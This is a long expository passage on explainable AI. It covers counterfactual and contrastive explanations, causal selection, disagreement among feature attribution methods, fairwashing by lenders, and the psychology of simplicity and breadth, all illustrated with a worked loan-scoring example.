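MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of feature k, is the median distance between people's values for that feature and the feature's median. A change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies a lot from person to person. This distance measure also tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

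Suppose that among the bank's applicants the spreads are 1 for income (that is, £10,000), 1 for missed payments and 3 for years in the job. Three single changes would each be enough for approval:

| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| One more year in the job | 6 − 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33 |
| £5,000 more income | 7 − 3 + 2 = 6 | 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5 |
| No missed payment | 6 − 0 + 2 = 8 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |

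The nearest change is the extra year, so the bank would tell her, "If you had been in your job for three years, we would have approved the loan." (Taken literally, the formula would penalise the third change for scoring 8 instead of exactly 6. Since any score of 6 or more brings approval, only the distances matter here.)

SHAP gave the missed payment the largest attribution, but of the three changes, removing it would take the applicant furthest from her current application. SHAP compares her with the average applicant, while the counterfactual compares her with the nearest version of herself that the bank would approve. She would be wrong to assume that the factor with the largest attribution is the easiest to fix.

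US lenders face a similar choice of foil, because credit law requires them to give specific reasons for a refusal. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two methods that the official guidance suggests. A lender can report where the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. The first method would pick the missed payment, but the second would not if most people who only just passed had missed one too.

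### Distance depends on choices

Wachter and colleagues tested several measures of distance on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to be different for each student to get an average prediction. When they first used squared differences without adjusting for spread, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, far above any real grade. After they divided by the spreads, as in the formula above, the student's grade average stayed at 2.7 and only the exam score changed, from 18.3 to 34.9.

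The search also gave students fractional or negative values for race, although the data recorded only 0 and 1. The fix was to restrict race to those two values. The loan case has the same problem. If the applicant could have missed two-thirds of a payment, she would score 6 − 2 + 2 = 6 at a distance of 0.33, the same distance as the extra year.

Even with sensible values, the result depends on who sets the scale. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the job, and another whose data make $10,000 equivalent to a year. If we read dollars as pounds, the applicant's extra year and extra £5,000 are equally near on the first scale, but the extra income is nearer on the second, even though the formula and the applicant are the same. They conclude that such scales are somewhat arbitrary from her point of view, and that a better measure would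 be how hard each change would be for her. But that varies from person to person, and a lender usually doesn't know it.

### Working out which foil someone means

*Explainable AI* (2017) acknowledges that it may be hard for a system to tell which contrast an observer has in mind. People infer this from each other's wording and tone. In an example from Miller, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too. Lipton's view is that a sensible foil shares most of its history with the fact, so a system could look for the foil among alternatives that nearly happened. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (Borg and Bex, 2021) also describes finding the foil as a challenge for AI. Its method, for systems that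 weigh competing arguments, looks for reasons that both support the conclusion and count against the foil, so it also needs to know what the foil is.

Choosing the foil can be hard even for loans, where anyone refused presumably wanted approval, because banks also set interest rates. Barocas and colleagues describe a careful borrower who would accept only a cheap loan. A counterfactual that shows her how to get an expensive one doesn't tell her what she wanted to know, and she may not realise that a cheaper loan was possible. A lender that chooses the foil for her could even choose the interest rate that earns it the most. Asking her which loan she wants would avoid this and take little effort.

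### Several counterfactuals can be true at once

All three changes in the loan table are correct counterfactuals. *Why Here and Not There?* (2022) notes that when several valid explanations exist, it is unclear which or how many to show the user, and that most methods do not address this problem.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, proved that no method of generating counterfactuals can have every property people might want. For example, no method can give an explanation in every case if each explanation must identify a part of the applicant's record such that any change to that part alone would reverse the decision. In the loan example, the missed payment doesn't qualify, because removing it would bring approval but changing it to two missed payments would not. Her income and her years in the job don't qualify either, since lowering them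 would not bring approval.

Most existing methods only give new values that would reverse the decision for this person if everything else stayed the same. "Three years in the job" is a correct counterfactual for this applicant, but it isn't a general rule, because someone with three years and a lower income could still fail. Amgoud and Cooper also proved that a method must sometimes give no explanation if it gives only new values that guarantee a different decision for anyone who has them.

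The usual reply is to give people several different counterfactuals and let them choose. The applicant, unlike the bank, knows whether she is about to get a raise. The method of Wachter and colleagues can produce a varied set by starting the search from different random points. However, Barocas and colleagues warn that a large enough set would eventually reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret. Even the first two rows of the loan table let the applicant work out that the bank values a year in the job as much as £5,000 of income.

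A set of counterfactuals large enough to help someone choose what to do may still be too small to help them challenge a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) considers people who want to know whether a decision depended on features that the decision-maker should not have used. The number of counterfactuals they need grows exponentially with the number of suspect features. Two features give three combinations to check (each alone and both together), and ten give 1,023.

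### Changes that nobody can make

The applicant can't go back and pay a bill on time. Researchers who study actionable recourse therefore limit the search to changes a person could make, which would rule out the third row of the table. This makes sense if the aim is advice, but *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* treats such advice as a recommendation, not as an explanation that gives reasons.

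But an impossible change may be the most important one to know about. In the law school test, the counterfactuals for both of the black students shown included changing their race to white. Nobody could follow that as advice, but it showed that the predictions depended on race. If the researchers had kept race fixed to make the advice practical, they would have hidden this. Wachter and colleagues add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. None of the white students' counterfactuals changed their race, even though the same network had scored them.

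### Changes that affect other things

The formula for the nearest change treats each input as if it could change by itself, but one action often changes several. Barocas and colleagues discuss an applicant who takes a better-paid job and thereby loses his years in the old one. If the invented applicant did this to earn £5,000 more, her score would fall to 7 − 3 + 0 = 4, and she would need to earn £45,000 in the new job to reach 6. If she instead stayed in her current job for six months and received a £2,500 raise, she would score 6.5 − 3 + 2.5 = 6. The bank would then approve her six months sooner than if she followed the advice to wait a year, and she would need only half of the extra £5,000.

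The counterfactual "£5,000 more income" is still true, because it describes the formula's result with her other inputs held constant. It becomes bad advice when she isn't told that the bank also counts years in the job. A bank could avoid this by listing what must stay the same, or by calculating the effects of whole actions, such as changing jobs. The second option requires a causal model of her life, and Barocas and colleagues argue that a lender would have to intrude on her privacy to learn enough to build one.

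Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. They wanted people to be able to check their own data for mistakes. A clerk who wrongly records a missed payment doesn't change the applicant's income, so treating the inputs as independent is reasonable for finding errors. They also considered causal models too difficult to build and to explain to laypeople. Their defence is weaker for advice about the future, another of their aims, because following that advice requires the applicant to act in the world.

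A bank may also retrain its model during the year she spends waiting, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that counterfactuals from one model often fail on others that perform about equally well. Barocas and colleagues note that Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who made the change would get the loan even if the model had since changed. That would protect her, but the bank might then have to lend to people its newer model classifies as risky.

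### Whether all explanation is contrastive

Most authors Miller reviews think that every why-question has a foil, even if nobody states it. He reports that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree, arguing that someone who asks a plain why-question out of curiosity may just want to follow the chain of causes that led to an event, and that people typically ask contrastive questions when something surprises them.

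Chance events support the dissenters. Lewis thought that we can explain why a chance event happened by describing what led up to it, but not why it happened rather than another possible outcome, because the same history could have led to either. Suppose a language model gives "refused" a 60% chance of being its next word and "declined" a 40% chance, then picks "refused" at random. We can explain the word by describing what in the prompt made it likely, but nothing explains why the model wrote "refused" rather than "declined". If Lewis is right, some explanations have no contrastive counterpart. We can still explain the probabilities contrastively, for instance why "refused" had a 60% chance with this prompt but only 5% with another.

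Other critics doubt that contrastive questions need a theory of their own. Miller describes Dennis Temple's argument that to ask "why P rather than Q?" is just to ask why P happened and Q did not. Mittelstadt and colleagues report that David-Hillel Ruben doubts that causal explanation is always contrastive, and thinks that traditional theories could deal with the contrasts even if it were.

Lipton answered that explaining P and explaining not-Q would take much more information than people ask for. In Miller's example, someone who knows only that the animal has four wings can say why the program labelled it a bee rather than a fly, but not everything that led to the label "bee". In the loan case the disagreement hardly matters, because the full formula is so short that the applicant can compare her score with her neighbour's herself. With more complicated systems, a full account may not help.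 Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke, whose owner is given a complete deduction of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the engine. Many of the causes it lists also keep the car running, so removing one might only stop the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

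## Selection: which causes an explanation should mention

A foil rules out some causes, but usually several remain. *Causal Judgment in the Wild* illustrates the problem with an imaginary machine that gives complete explanations. When asked why a forest caught fire, the machine lists the lightning, the dead tree, the dry leaves, the months of drought, the oxygen in the air, the laws of thermodynamics, and so on. A person would just say that lightning caused the fire.

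Psychologists call this choice causal selection. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, distinguish it from causal inference, finding out what the causes are. In causal selection, a person already knows the causes and judges which matter most.

In the loan case, with approval as the foil, all three of the applicant's figures remain candidates for the explanation, because a change in any one of them could have reversed the refusal. Miller describes Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, which could in principle rank such causes. A cause's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. For this applicant, N is 0 for all three figures, so each is fully responsible and the measure ranks them equally.

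### Abnormal causes

In *A conversational model of causal explanation*, Hilton (1991) argues that people's choice of causes is quite orderly, whereas John Stuart Mill thought it capricious. He takes an example from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, in which a train would not have crashed if it had been slower, if it had carried a lighter load, or if a rail had not been bent. If trains normally travel at that speed with that load, people name the bent rail as the cause.

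Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, proposed that people generally explain an event by picking out the abnormal condition. In one case, Ralph trips over Linda while dancing. Participants learned that the same thing happens with almost all their other partners and has nearly always happened to these two before. They concluded that there was something special about both Ralph and Linda. In another case, Sally buys something in a supermarket, as almost everyone does there and as she does in almost every other supermarket. Participants said there was nothing special about Sally, the shop or the occasion. Participants had the same pattern of information in both cases, but they knew that dancers don't usually trip and that shoppers usually buy something.

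*Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* summarises one account of why this happens, by Halpern and Hitchcock. People test a cause by imagining the world without it, and they prefer to imagine worlds that are more normal than the real one. It is much easier to imagine that an arsonist never lit his match than that the air had no oxygen.

Konuk and colleagues report that this preference reverses when each cause would have been enough by itself, and people tend to choose the more normal cause. Suppose another applicant earns £5,000, has missed three payments and has spent four years in the job. Either the income or the missed payments alone would have led the bank to reject an otherwise average application. If low incomes are common among the bank's applicants and three missed payments are rare, people should tend to blame the income.

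For the original applicant, the abnormal condition is probably the missed payment, assuming most applicants have a clean record. SHAP also ranks it first, but SHAP's ranking depends on the weights too, so a common shortfall in a heavily weighted feature can outrank a rare event.

### Control, intention and robustness

People also favour causes that someone could have controlled. Miller describes an experiment by Girotto and colleagues about a Mr Bianchi, who comes home late and finds his wife dying. He was late because he had stopped at a bar and because of three events outside his control, such as heavy traffic. Asked which event they would undo, people overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence. They were less inclined to choose it if an asthma attack had forced him to stop. *An Investigation of Factors Influencing Causal Attributions in Managerial Decision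 Making* (Narayanan and Lehmann, 1998) also found a bias towards infrequent or controllable causes, in a marketing setting.

Intention strengthens the effect. In another study that Miller reviews, participants rated explanations of an accident caused by ice on a road. They rated the explanation highest when someone had deliberately sprayed water on the road, lower when someone had spilled it unintentionally, and lowest when it came from a storm.

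These preferences suit people who want to assign blame or prevent a repetition, but they may not match how a system works. The loan formula subtracts three points whether the applicant forgot the payment or was in hospital. Preferences also depend on whose side the explainer takes. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine themselves as relatives of a man killed in a car crash. These people mostly wished he had not made unusual choices, such as taking an unfamiliar route. People who took the side of the other driver's family more often wished that driver had acted differently. Similarly, a bank that explains a refusal will naturally look at the applicant's record. From her side, the bank's threshold is just as much a cause, since she would have got the loan if it had been 5.

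A cause is robust if it would still have produced the outcome under somewhat different conditions. Several authors in Miller's review hold that robust causes make better explanations. The applicant's single missed payment is a fragile cause, because with one more year in the job she would have got the loan despite it. Four missed payments would be a robust cause of refusal, because an applicant with that record and four years in the job would need an income of £70,000 to reach 6 points.

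### What the explainee does not already know

Hilton argues that an explanation is part of a conversation and should follow its rules. He takes these from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed four maxims for cooperative talk:

- **Quality:** say what is true, or at least likely to be true.
- **Quantity:** give as much information as the listener needs, and no more.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
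- **Manner:** be clear.

The maxims can conflict. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, "something about the booster rocket" was a safe explanation but too vague to be useful. Each more precise version was more informative but also more likely to be wrong.

In Hilton's model, an explainer first works out what happened and then selects from that account the causes that answer the question. An explainer of the Challenger disaster would mention the faulty seals to someone asking about the shuttle's design, and the cold weather that stiffened the seals to someone asking about the decision to launch that day.

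Hilton tested whether relevance matters separately from truth. Participants considered the explanation that a watch broke because a hammer hit it, then learned that the blow was part of a routine factory test. They still believed the explanation was true but rated it less informative, relevant and good, presumably because a routine blow doesn't distinguish this watch from those that survive. In a comparison case, participants learned that a factory worker with lung cancer smoked heavily and had a family history of the disease, and they also became less confident that the factory had caused it.

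People adjust which causes they mention to what the listener knows. *Attribution in Conversational Context* reports experiments on this. In one that Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight. Each had to explain the assault to a partner who supposedly knew about George's character, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants tended to cite an abnormal factor they thought their partner didn't know about.

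By this principle, the bank should perhaps tell the applicant about her time in her job. She knows she missed a payment and can guess that it counted against her, but she may not know that the bank considers years of employment. The abnormality principle instead favours mentioning the missed payment. The choice between the two depends on what she already knows and, more broadly, on who is asking.

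Listing every cause to be safe can make people give too little weight to the important ones. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from how many hours he studied each week. When they added irrelevant details about him, the predictions became less extreme. The effect disappeared when people learned that the details had been picked at random, which suggests that they had otherwise assumed the details were relevant because they were included. Similarly, if a bank lists twenty minor factors in a decision, an applicant may underrate the one that mattered.

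In more recent models, speakers select causes to help the listener act. In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues (2024) varied listeners' goals and the actions open to them across twelve conditions. As their model predicted, people preferred true explanations that pointed the listener to the best action. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) build a formal theory on the same idea and use it to derive familiar explanatory virtues and the effects of norms on causal judgement.

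Most of these experiments told people what the causes were. In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025), 284 participants also had to infer some of what had happened. They showed the usual signs of selection, but their preferences differed from the theories' predictions in important ways. This result matters for AI because an explainer often has to infer what a complex model did before choosing which causes to mention.

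### Whether selectivity helps people learn

The psychologists Tania Lombrozo and Emily Liquin propose that people are picky about explanations because pickiness helps them learn. The hypothesis predicts that people will be most curious about questions whose answers would teach them something useful, and most satisfied by explanations that do so.

The evidence on curiosity is consistent with this. When people rated "why" questions from internet forums, the strongest predictors of their curiosity were how much they expected to learn and how useful they expected the answer to be. In another task, people were more curious when a mathematical model predicted that the answer would provide more information.

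How satisfying people find an explanation depends on how much they think they have learned from it. In one experiment, participants took a fake test that supposedly identified which explanations they would learn from best. The researchers then randomly labelled explanations "high" or "low". Participants thought they had learned more from those labelled "high" and found them more satisfying. Actual learning, measured with multiple-choice and recall tests, was only weakly and inconsistently linked to satisfaction. Lombrozo and Liquin suggest that satisfaction may help learning indirectly, because an unsatisfying explanation prompts people to keep looking.

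*Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024) gives more direct evidence that selected causes can help people learn. Participants tried to infer the hidden rule that decided the outcome of random draws from urns. Those who also learned which draws other people had judged to be the cause came significantly closer to the rule than those who saw only the outcomes.

Lombrozo notes that the preferences that help people find broad patterns can also lead to systematic errors. In an experiment described in Miller's review, people who explained examples to themselves while learning categories did better on typical cases and worse on exceptions. The evidence supports selecting causes, but it gives developers little reason to treat a high satisfaction rating as proof that users have learned how a system works.

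### Causes and probabilities

Miller gives one of his main findings the heading "Probabilities probably don't matter", but he immediately adds that truth and likelihood are important in explanation.

The most probable explanation is not always the best. Investigators were certain that there was oxygen in the air when Challenger exploded, whereas the faulty seal was only a likely cause. The seal is still the better explanation because everyone takes the oxygen for granted.

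The other part is that a statistical generalisation doesn't satisfy people unless a cause accompanies it. Miller supports this mainly with examples. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students did. She would be more satisfied to hear why most students did, and more still to hear what went wrong in her own paper. In another example, someone draws a red ball from a bag that contains only red balls. "All the balls in the bag are red" doesn't explain why this ball is red, since someone must have painted it. But a generalisation can explain if it answers the right question, and this one is a good explanation of why the person drew a red ball.

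Miller's finding is about answers to "why?" questions, so it doesn't settle whether an AI system should show its confidence, meaning its estimate of the probability that its output is correct. Confidence helps people decide whether to accept the output. Suppose the bank finds that one in ten borrowers with a score of 5 fails to repay. The applicant can't learn from this why she scored 5, but a loan officer who can overrule the system would want to know it. Experiments are needed to find out whether such figures improve people's decisions.

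### How attribution methods select

People who use feature attribution methods such as SHAP usually select only the few features with the largest attributions, known as the top k. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods. They typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features, and 21 called these the most critical information they relied on.

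Other methods select while they calculate. A developer who fits a simple linear model to a complex one can add a sparsity penalty, which makes the fit minimise

error + λ Σ |wⱼ|

where wⱼ is the weight of feature j and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Small weights then drop to exactly zero. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated features on equal scales, the penalty moves every weight towards zero by the same amount. If that amount were 1, the loan weights of 2, −3 and 1 would become 1, −2 and 0. Years in the job would vanish from the explanation, although each year still adds a point to the score.

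Neither procedure accounts for what is abnormal, what the applicant could control or what she already knows. When he wrote his review, Miller knew of no study that had used people's biases to select causes for an AI explanation.

In the loan case, the applicant scored 7 points less than the average applicant, and the missed payment accounts for 3 of those points. If the bank mentions only this top feature, it leaves out the other 4 points, and she may wait for the missed payment to disappear from her record when a smaller change would be enough. A list of the top two features would be arbitrary, because income and years in the job tie for second at −2 points each.

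Ranking single features can also miss a good combination. Konuk and colleagues showed 356 people a game in which a player draws a ball from each of three urns and wins with at least two coloured balls. The chances of drawing a coloured ball were 5%, 50% and 95%. The player drew three coloured balls and won. People rated the 5% and 95% draws about equally as causes of the win, but they rated the 50% and 95% pair clearly higher than the 5% and 50% pair, perhaps because most wins in this game come from the 50% and 95% urns. Adding or averaging the single ratings would have scored the two pairs about equally. People thus seem to judge a pair of causes as a unit, which a list of separate attributions doesn't capture.

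### When methods disagree

SHAP and the derivative gave the applicant's features different numbers. A third method, gradient × input, multiplies each feature's value by its derivative. For the loan formula, this amounts to comparing the applicant with someone who has zero income, no missed payments and no time in the job.

| Feature | SHAP | Derivative | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −2 | 2 | 6 |
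| Missed payments | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Years in job | −2 | 1 | 2 |

SHAP ranks the missed payment first, but gradient × input ranks income first and gives it the opposite sign from SHAP. All three columns are correct. Her income puts her 2 points below the average applicant and 6 points above someone with no income.

Krishna and colleagues defined several measures of such disagreement. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. For SHAP and gradient × input, it is 0 when k is 1. Sign agreement counts only the shared features that have the same sign. For SHAP and the derivative, it is 1/3 when k is 3, since only the missed payment qualifies. One data scientist they interviewed had seen one explanation show a bankruptcy contributing to a loan denial and another show it counting against the denial.

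They then compared six methods on real data. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on loan applications, which had more features. They disagreed severely on news text, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on which regions mattered, while methods that score single pixels hardly agreed.

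In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace much of this to choices that users rarely see. One is the reference point, as in the loan table. Another is what it means for a feature to be absent. A method might replace the applicant's income with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who share her other two figures. If those people also earn about £30,000, removing her income from the full set of features changes nothing under the second approach. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "which method is correct?" is usually the wrong question, because each method meets different mathematical conditions.

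That is true of the loan table, but it doesn't justify every disagreement. Krishna and colleagues found that methods disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on simpler models, and suggest that the methods may be producing different false explanations. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) uses simulations to test whether methods attribute correctly, and warns that the choice of reference point and the way software displays the results can lead to misinterpretation.

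Practitioners have no settled way to choose when explanation methods disagree. In 86% of responses to a survey by Krishna and colleagues, they either relied on arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. The bank's staff would then not have to choose, but the methods could agree on a ranking that doesn't answer the applicant's question.

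### Misleading people with true statements

Anyone who selects causes can mislead without saying anything false. Suppose the bank also takes 2 points off applicants from certain postcodes, which may stand in for ethnicity. An applicant from one of them earns £30,000, has missed one payment and has spent three years in the job. She would have scored 6 and got the loan, but the postcode rule cuts her score to 4. The missed payment cost her 3 points, more than any other factor. A bank that reports only the largest factor can truthfully blame the missed payment without mentioning the postcode.

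Listeners make this worse by inferring more from an explanation than it states. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference from explanation*, found that people could infer from an explanation how normal the cited cause was if they knew how the causes combined, and vice versa. An applicant who assumes that the bank is following Grice's maxims will infer that her postcode didn't matter if the bank doesn't mention it.

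An apparently neutral source may be especially persuasive. In a study that Miller describes, people read an account of a car accident from either a bystander or one of the drivers. Those who read the bystander's account later recalled its false assumptions as facts, but those who read the driver's did not. Applicants may similarly be less skeptical if they think a computer chose the reasons impartially.

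A lender could also run several explanation methods and publish the result that ranks the awkward factor lowest. Even the two methods that US official guidance suggests can give different reasons. Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that explanation methods can be used for "fairwashing", or making a biased model look fair.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report the assumptions behind their attributions. If lenders had to commit to these choices before seeing any applications, they couldn't pick a method to suit each case. But a lender that committed to naming only the top feature would still leave out the postcode.

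A lender could also say how much its list leaves out. Because SHAP attributions add up to the whole shortfall, it could write, "You lost 8 points, 3 for a missed payment and 5 for other factors." The applicant would then know there were other factors to ask about, but not what they were.

If the bank disclosed every factor, she would know, and some evidence supports leaning toward full disclosure. Kulesza and colleagues gave people explanations of song recommendations that varied in soundness (whether what they said was correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the causes). People liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when given them. Complete but less sound explanations helped people understand more, but reduced their trust. The researchers recommend making explanations sound and complete without overwhelming people. The bank can do this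 by listing every factor when there are four, but not when there are thousands. An applicant would then need someone independent, with access to the full list, to check what the bank had left out.

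## Simplicity, breadth and other marks of a good explanation

An explainer who chooses which causes to mention already knows what the causes are. An auditor who has the bank's past decisions but not its formula doesn't, and many different rules would account for the same decisions. To decide between such rival explanations, philosophers have proposed a number of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make one explanation better than another. The main ones are:

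- **Simplicity:** it uses few causes or assumptions. "The bank refuses anyone who has missed a payment" is simpler than a formula with three terms.
- **Breadth:** it accounts for many facts. A rule that predicts both refusals and interest rates is broader than one that predicts only refusals.
- **Coherence:** its parts don't contradict each other, and it fits what people already know.
- **Precision:** it rules out a lot. "The bank refuses anyone who scores below 6" is more precise than "the bank refuses risky applicants", which fits almost any decision.
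- **Unification:** it connects facts, so that knowing one helps to predict another. If the bank penalises certain postcodes, one resident's refusal makes a neighbour's more likely.

Simplicity and breadth are loosely defined. Lombrozo's review *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* points out that a simple explanation could be one with few causes, few kinds of cause, a short description or little flexibility. It is also unclear whether an explanation counts as broader if it predicts more facts but less precisely.

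Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation, the one most probably true, from the loveliest, the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. Saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" is likely to be true but gives little understanding, while a conspiracy theory that ties ten unrelated events together may be lovely but unlikely. He thought people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, which makes sense only if lovely explanations tend to be true.

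### How strongly people prefer a single cause

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) told students about an alien called Treda, who has sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only the first, and a Humel infection only the second. When asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96% of the students chose Tritchet's syndrome alone.

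That could be sound reasoning, because an alien is more likely to have one disease than two if all three are rare and about equally common. In the next experiment, she told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In every version, 50 had Tritchet's syndrome. In one version, 268 had Morad's disease and 280 had a Humel infection, so about 100 aliens would have both by chance, making that pair twice as likely as Tritchet's syndrome. In a third experiment, 108 students watched test results for individual aliens on a screen instead of seeing the totals.

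| Odds of one disease against two | Chose one disease (totals given) | Chose one disease (aliens on screen) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 1 to 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 39% | 41% |

The students took the odds into account, but many still chose a single disease as the explanation when two were far more likely. Poor maths doesn't explain this, because 69% of students in the second experiment solved a problem that needed the same kind of calculation, and those students were hardly less likely than the rest to choose the single disease.

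Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2017), in *Opponent Uses of Simplicity and Complexity in Causal Explanation*, report that Lombrozo's participants would not accept two diseases unless the odds favoured them by a factor of four. Lombrozo's paper doesn't quite support this. The students in her second experiment chose as if one disease had been about four times as likely as two before they took the figures into account. Four is a statistical estimate for the whole group, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 6, not the odds at which they switched. Of the odds that Lombrozo tested, only ten to one led most students to choose two diseases.

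Students who chose the single-disease explanation, Tritchet's syndrome, also tended to remember that disease as more common than it was. About 7% of the aliens had it. When having the other two diseases together was twice as likely as having Tritchet's, students who chose Tritchet's estimated its frequency after the third experiment at 19% on average, and the others estimated 8%. When the pair was ten times as likely, the estimates were 29% and 10%. The two groups' estimates for the other two diseases showed no such difference. An auditor who settles on one neat reason for a run of refusals may likewise remember it as more common than it was.

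The preference nearly disappeared in a fourth experiment, in which Lombrozo used odds of three to two in favour of two diseases and also told participants how many aliens had each pair of diseases. Only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% at the same odds in the second experiment. People seem to fall back on simplicity when they would otherwise have to work out the probabilities.

### Counting only unexplained causes

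Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, asked which causes people count when they judge how simple an explanation is. In their main scenario, Treda has symptoms that Tritchet's and Morad's diseases cause together. A third disease, Hummel's, can cause both of those diseases. Treda may have Hummel's disease, which caused the other two, or she may have developed the other two independently. The first explanation has three causes, only one of them unexplained, while the second has two, both unexplained.

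Most participants (83%) chose the first explanation, although they would have preferred the second if they were counting every cause. In a comparison scenario, where both explanations had one unexplained cause but one had an extra step, 44% chose the longer one. Only 36 people took part, but a second experiment with 291 found the same pattern after participants had seen how often the diseases occurred together. About half of the people recruited failed comprehension checks, so the results describe fairly careful readers.

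Pacer and Lombrozo also found that memories were more distorted when people chose an explanation before estimating the frequencies than when they estimated first. This suggests that committing to a simple explanation causes at least part of the distortion.

The loan applicant could explain her record in the way people seem to prefer. Losing her previous job reduced her income, made her miss a payment and left her with only two years in her new job. Of these four causes, only the job loss is unexplained. A feature attribution can't give this explanation because the bank's formula has no term for losing a job. It lists three separate factors, which people may find less satisfying even though it describes the system correctly.

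### When people prefer more causes

In the alien experiments, diseases always caused their symptoms, so one disease accounted for the symptoms as fully as two. Causes are usually less reliable, and a second cause can then make the outcome more likely. Johnson and colleagues found that people take this into account. Participants judged that they were more likely to meet an elf with one disease at random than an elf with two, but that the elf with two diseases was more likely to develop both symptoms. In another experiment, the preference for a single disease was weaker when the diseases caused their symptoms only some of the time.

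Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, got the opposite result on the second question, with people expecting the single disease to produce both symptoms more reliably. They attribute the difference to what the two sets of scenarios implied about how the diseases work. They also found that people rated simple explanations as more probable and more satisfying, even after controlling for people's estimates of how common the diseases were and how reliably they caused the symptoms. Giving people exact figures weakened the effect overall but hardly changed it for satisfaction. People therefore seem to like simple explanations partly for reasons unrelated to probability.

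Outside the laboratory, people often prefer complex explanations. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which the best everyday explanations from the internet tended to be fairly complex. In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) reconcile these findings with the laboratory results by proposing that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event, and their four studies support this. By this account, a single reason might satisfy someone asking why one loan was refused, but not someone asking why a bank's lending to a whole town collapsed.

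Sehl, Denison and Friedman attribute the preference for simple explanations to a broader preference for efficiency. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* summarises their seven experiments, in which 2,820 people learned of simple and complex ways to produce an outcome. Some judged them as explanations of the outcome, and others as methods for producing it. Both groups preferred the simple ways when they had no statistics. When they learned how common or reliable the causes were, the preference often shrank or reversed in both groups. Temple Law School's *BRAIN LESSONS* quotes the researchers' reasoning that citing fewer causes is an efficient way to describe an outcome, just as using fewer is an efficient way to produce it. If they are right, people like simple explanations for much the same reason that they like simple methods, and this preference is not evidence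 that simple explanations are true.

### Breadth and predictions nobody has checked

People also prefer broad explanations. In an experiment Lombrozo describes, Cheryl has nausea, weight gain and fatigue. People strongly preferred "she is pregnant", which explains all three, to "she has a stomach virus", which explains only the nausea. When nausea was her only symptom, they preferred the virus. As with simplicity, this may just be good reasoning about probabilities, since three symptoms are stronger evidence of pregnancy than one.

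Looking for a broad explanation can help people learn. In another experiment, participants studied drawings of eight imaginary creatures, each either a glorp or a drent. An obvious rule about body shape correctly classified six of them, and a subtler rule about feet classified all eight. People who had to explain why each creature belonged to its category were more likely to find the subtler rule than people who described the creatures or thought aloud. But when there was no general rule, explaining slowed people down and led to more errors. An engineer who tries to explain a neural network's mistakes could have the same problem if the mistakes have no common cause.

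The preference for breadth reverses when some of the predictions are untested. Suppose one disease always causes abnormal blood levels of alanine, and another always causes abnormal levels of both alanine and valine. A patient has abnormal alanine, and the valine result hasn't arrived. If the diseases are equally common, the evidence favours neither, but people tend to choose the disease that affects only alanine. Lombrozo reports some support for the idea that they guess the missing result will be normal, because abnormal results are rare, and then treat their guess as evidence.

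### The virtues as parts of a probability calculation

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, argue that several virtues are parts of a single calculation. Bayes' rule says that the probability of an explanation E, given some facts x₁ to xₙ, is proportional to its prior probability (how likely it was before anyone knew the facts) multiplied by the probability it gives to the facts. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the result splits into parts:

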